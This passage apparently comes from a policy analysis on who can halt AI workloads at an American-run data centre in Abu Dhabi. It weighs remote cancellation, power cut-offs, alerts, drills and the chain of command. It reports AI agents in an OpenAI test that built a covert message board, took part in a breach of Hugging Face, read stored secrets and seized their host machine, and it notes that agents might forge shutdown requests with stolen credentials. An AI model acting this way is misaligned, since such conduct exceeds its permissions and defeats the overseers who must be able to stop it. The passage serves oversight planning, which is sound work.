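Delay would also hurt the American side. Brookings researchers stress how quickly losing access to such a site could become a strategic disadvantage. A company that went months without much of its computing capacity might press Washington to settle.

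### Who gains from speed

In a fast crisis, the host can disconnect a building in minutes without anybody's password, but for most dangers inside a model, that speed is useful only after an American company has told the host what is happening. In July, only OpenAI had the records that showed what its agents were doing, and it overlooked them. An Emirati utility would have had no such records. Governments can also be slow to act on a warning. Australia's government took nine days to pass OpenAI's warning from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

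Others expect speed to favour the American operator, and they are probably right if the company moves first. A remote cancellation takes minutes, while a takeover requires the host's officials to agree, send police to the site and find technicians who know the system. Surprise also favours the company, because it can lock the checkpoints before anyone in Abu Dhabi knows there is a dispute.

That argument fails if the company hesitates. OpenAI's staff had seen the improvised message board two weeks before the attack and left the test running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several more warnings that the company missed or did not act on. A tenant that gets an uncertain warning during a valuable run has a reason to wait for better evidence. The host may also decide much faster than a large company, because G42's chairman is the national security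 adviser and could have the outside line cut with one call.

The advantage therefore belongs to whoever learns of the danger first and already knows what to do about it. In a crisis lasting hours, that would normally be the American company, and Washington would have to rely on the company's judgement. The US government has its best chance in a dispute lasting weeks, because it has time to issue orders and the host may not yet have organised its response. Over months, the host gains the advantage in anything it can already do with the machines, while Washington keeps the advantage over future growth.

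### What preparation would change

Preparation mostly shortens the time it takes to decide and give an order. A president could settle in advance which signs justify a pause, who may order one and whom that person should call. The tenant could give its engineers standing permission to cancel a run without asking an executive. OpenAI says it is clarifying who may pause its work in such incidents, and is building a way to end tests automatically if on-call staff do not answer an alert quickly.

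If OpenAI's current 30-minute limit had applied on 19 July, responders would have begun stopping the tests about five hours earlier, before the agents read the stored secrets or took over the machine they were running on. But the limit would have saved no time during the preceding eight days, when no alert had connected the agents with Hugging Face. In a fast crisis, better monitoring therefore helps more than a faster chain of command.

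In the Medicare case, a direct line between OpenAI and the Australian government could have removed most of the nine days between the e-mail and the call to the prime minister's office, but not the 84 days before the e-mail. OpenAI had known of the access for 29 of those 84 days, and a rule requiring immediate notice would have helped shorten that part of the delay. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify those affected immediately.

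In Abu Dhabi, a standing procedure could let the tenant ask the site's managers directly to switch off the power and generators, without waiting for two governments to confer. Managers would need a reliable way to verify the request, since an attacker or an agent with stolen credentials might send a false one.

Drills could replace several of the table's estimates with measurements. The tenant and the site's managers could time how long the generators last, and check whether a cancellation reaches every job and whether the official who can instruct the utility answers the phone at night. They would have to repeat the drill after each large change to the cluster. Drills would also teach Emirati officials which lines, accounts and people a run depends on, which would help them if they ever wanted to keep one going.
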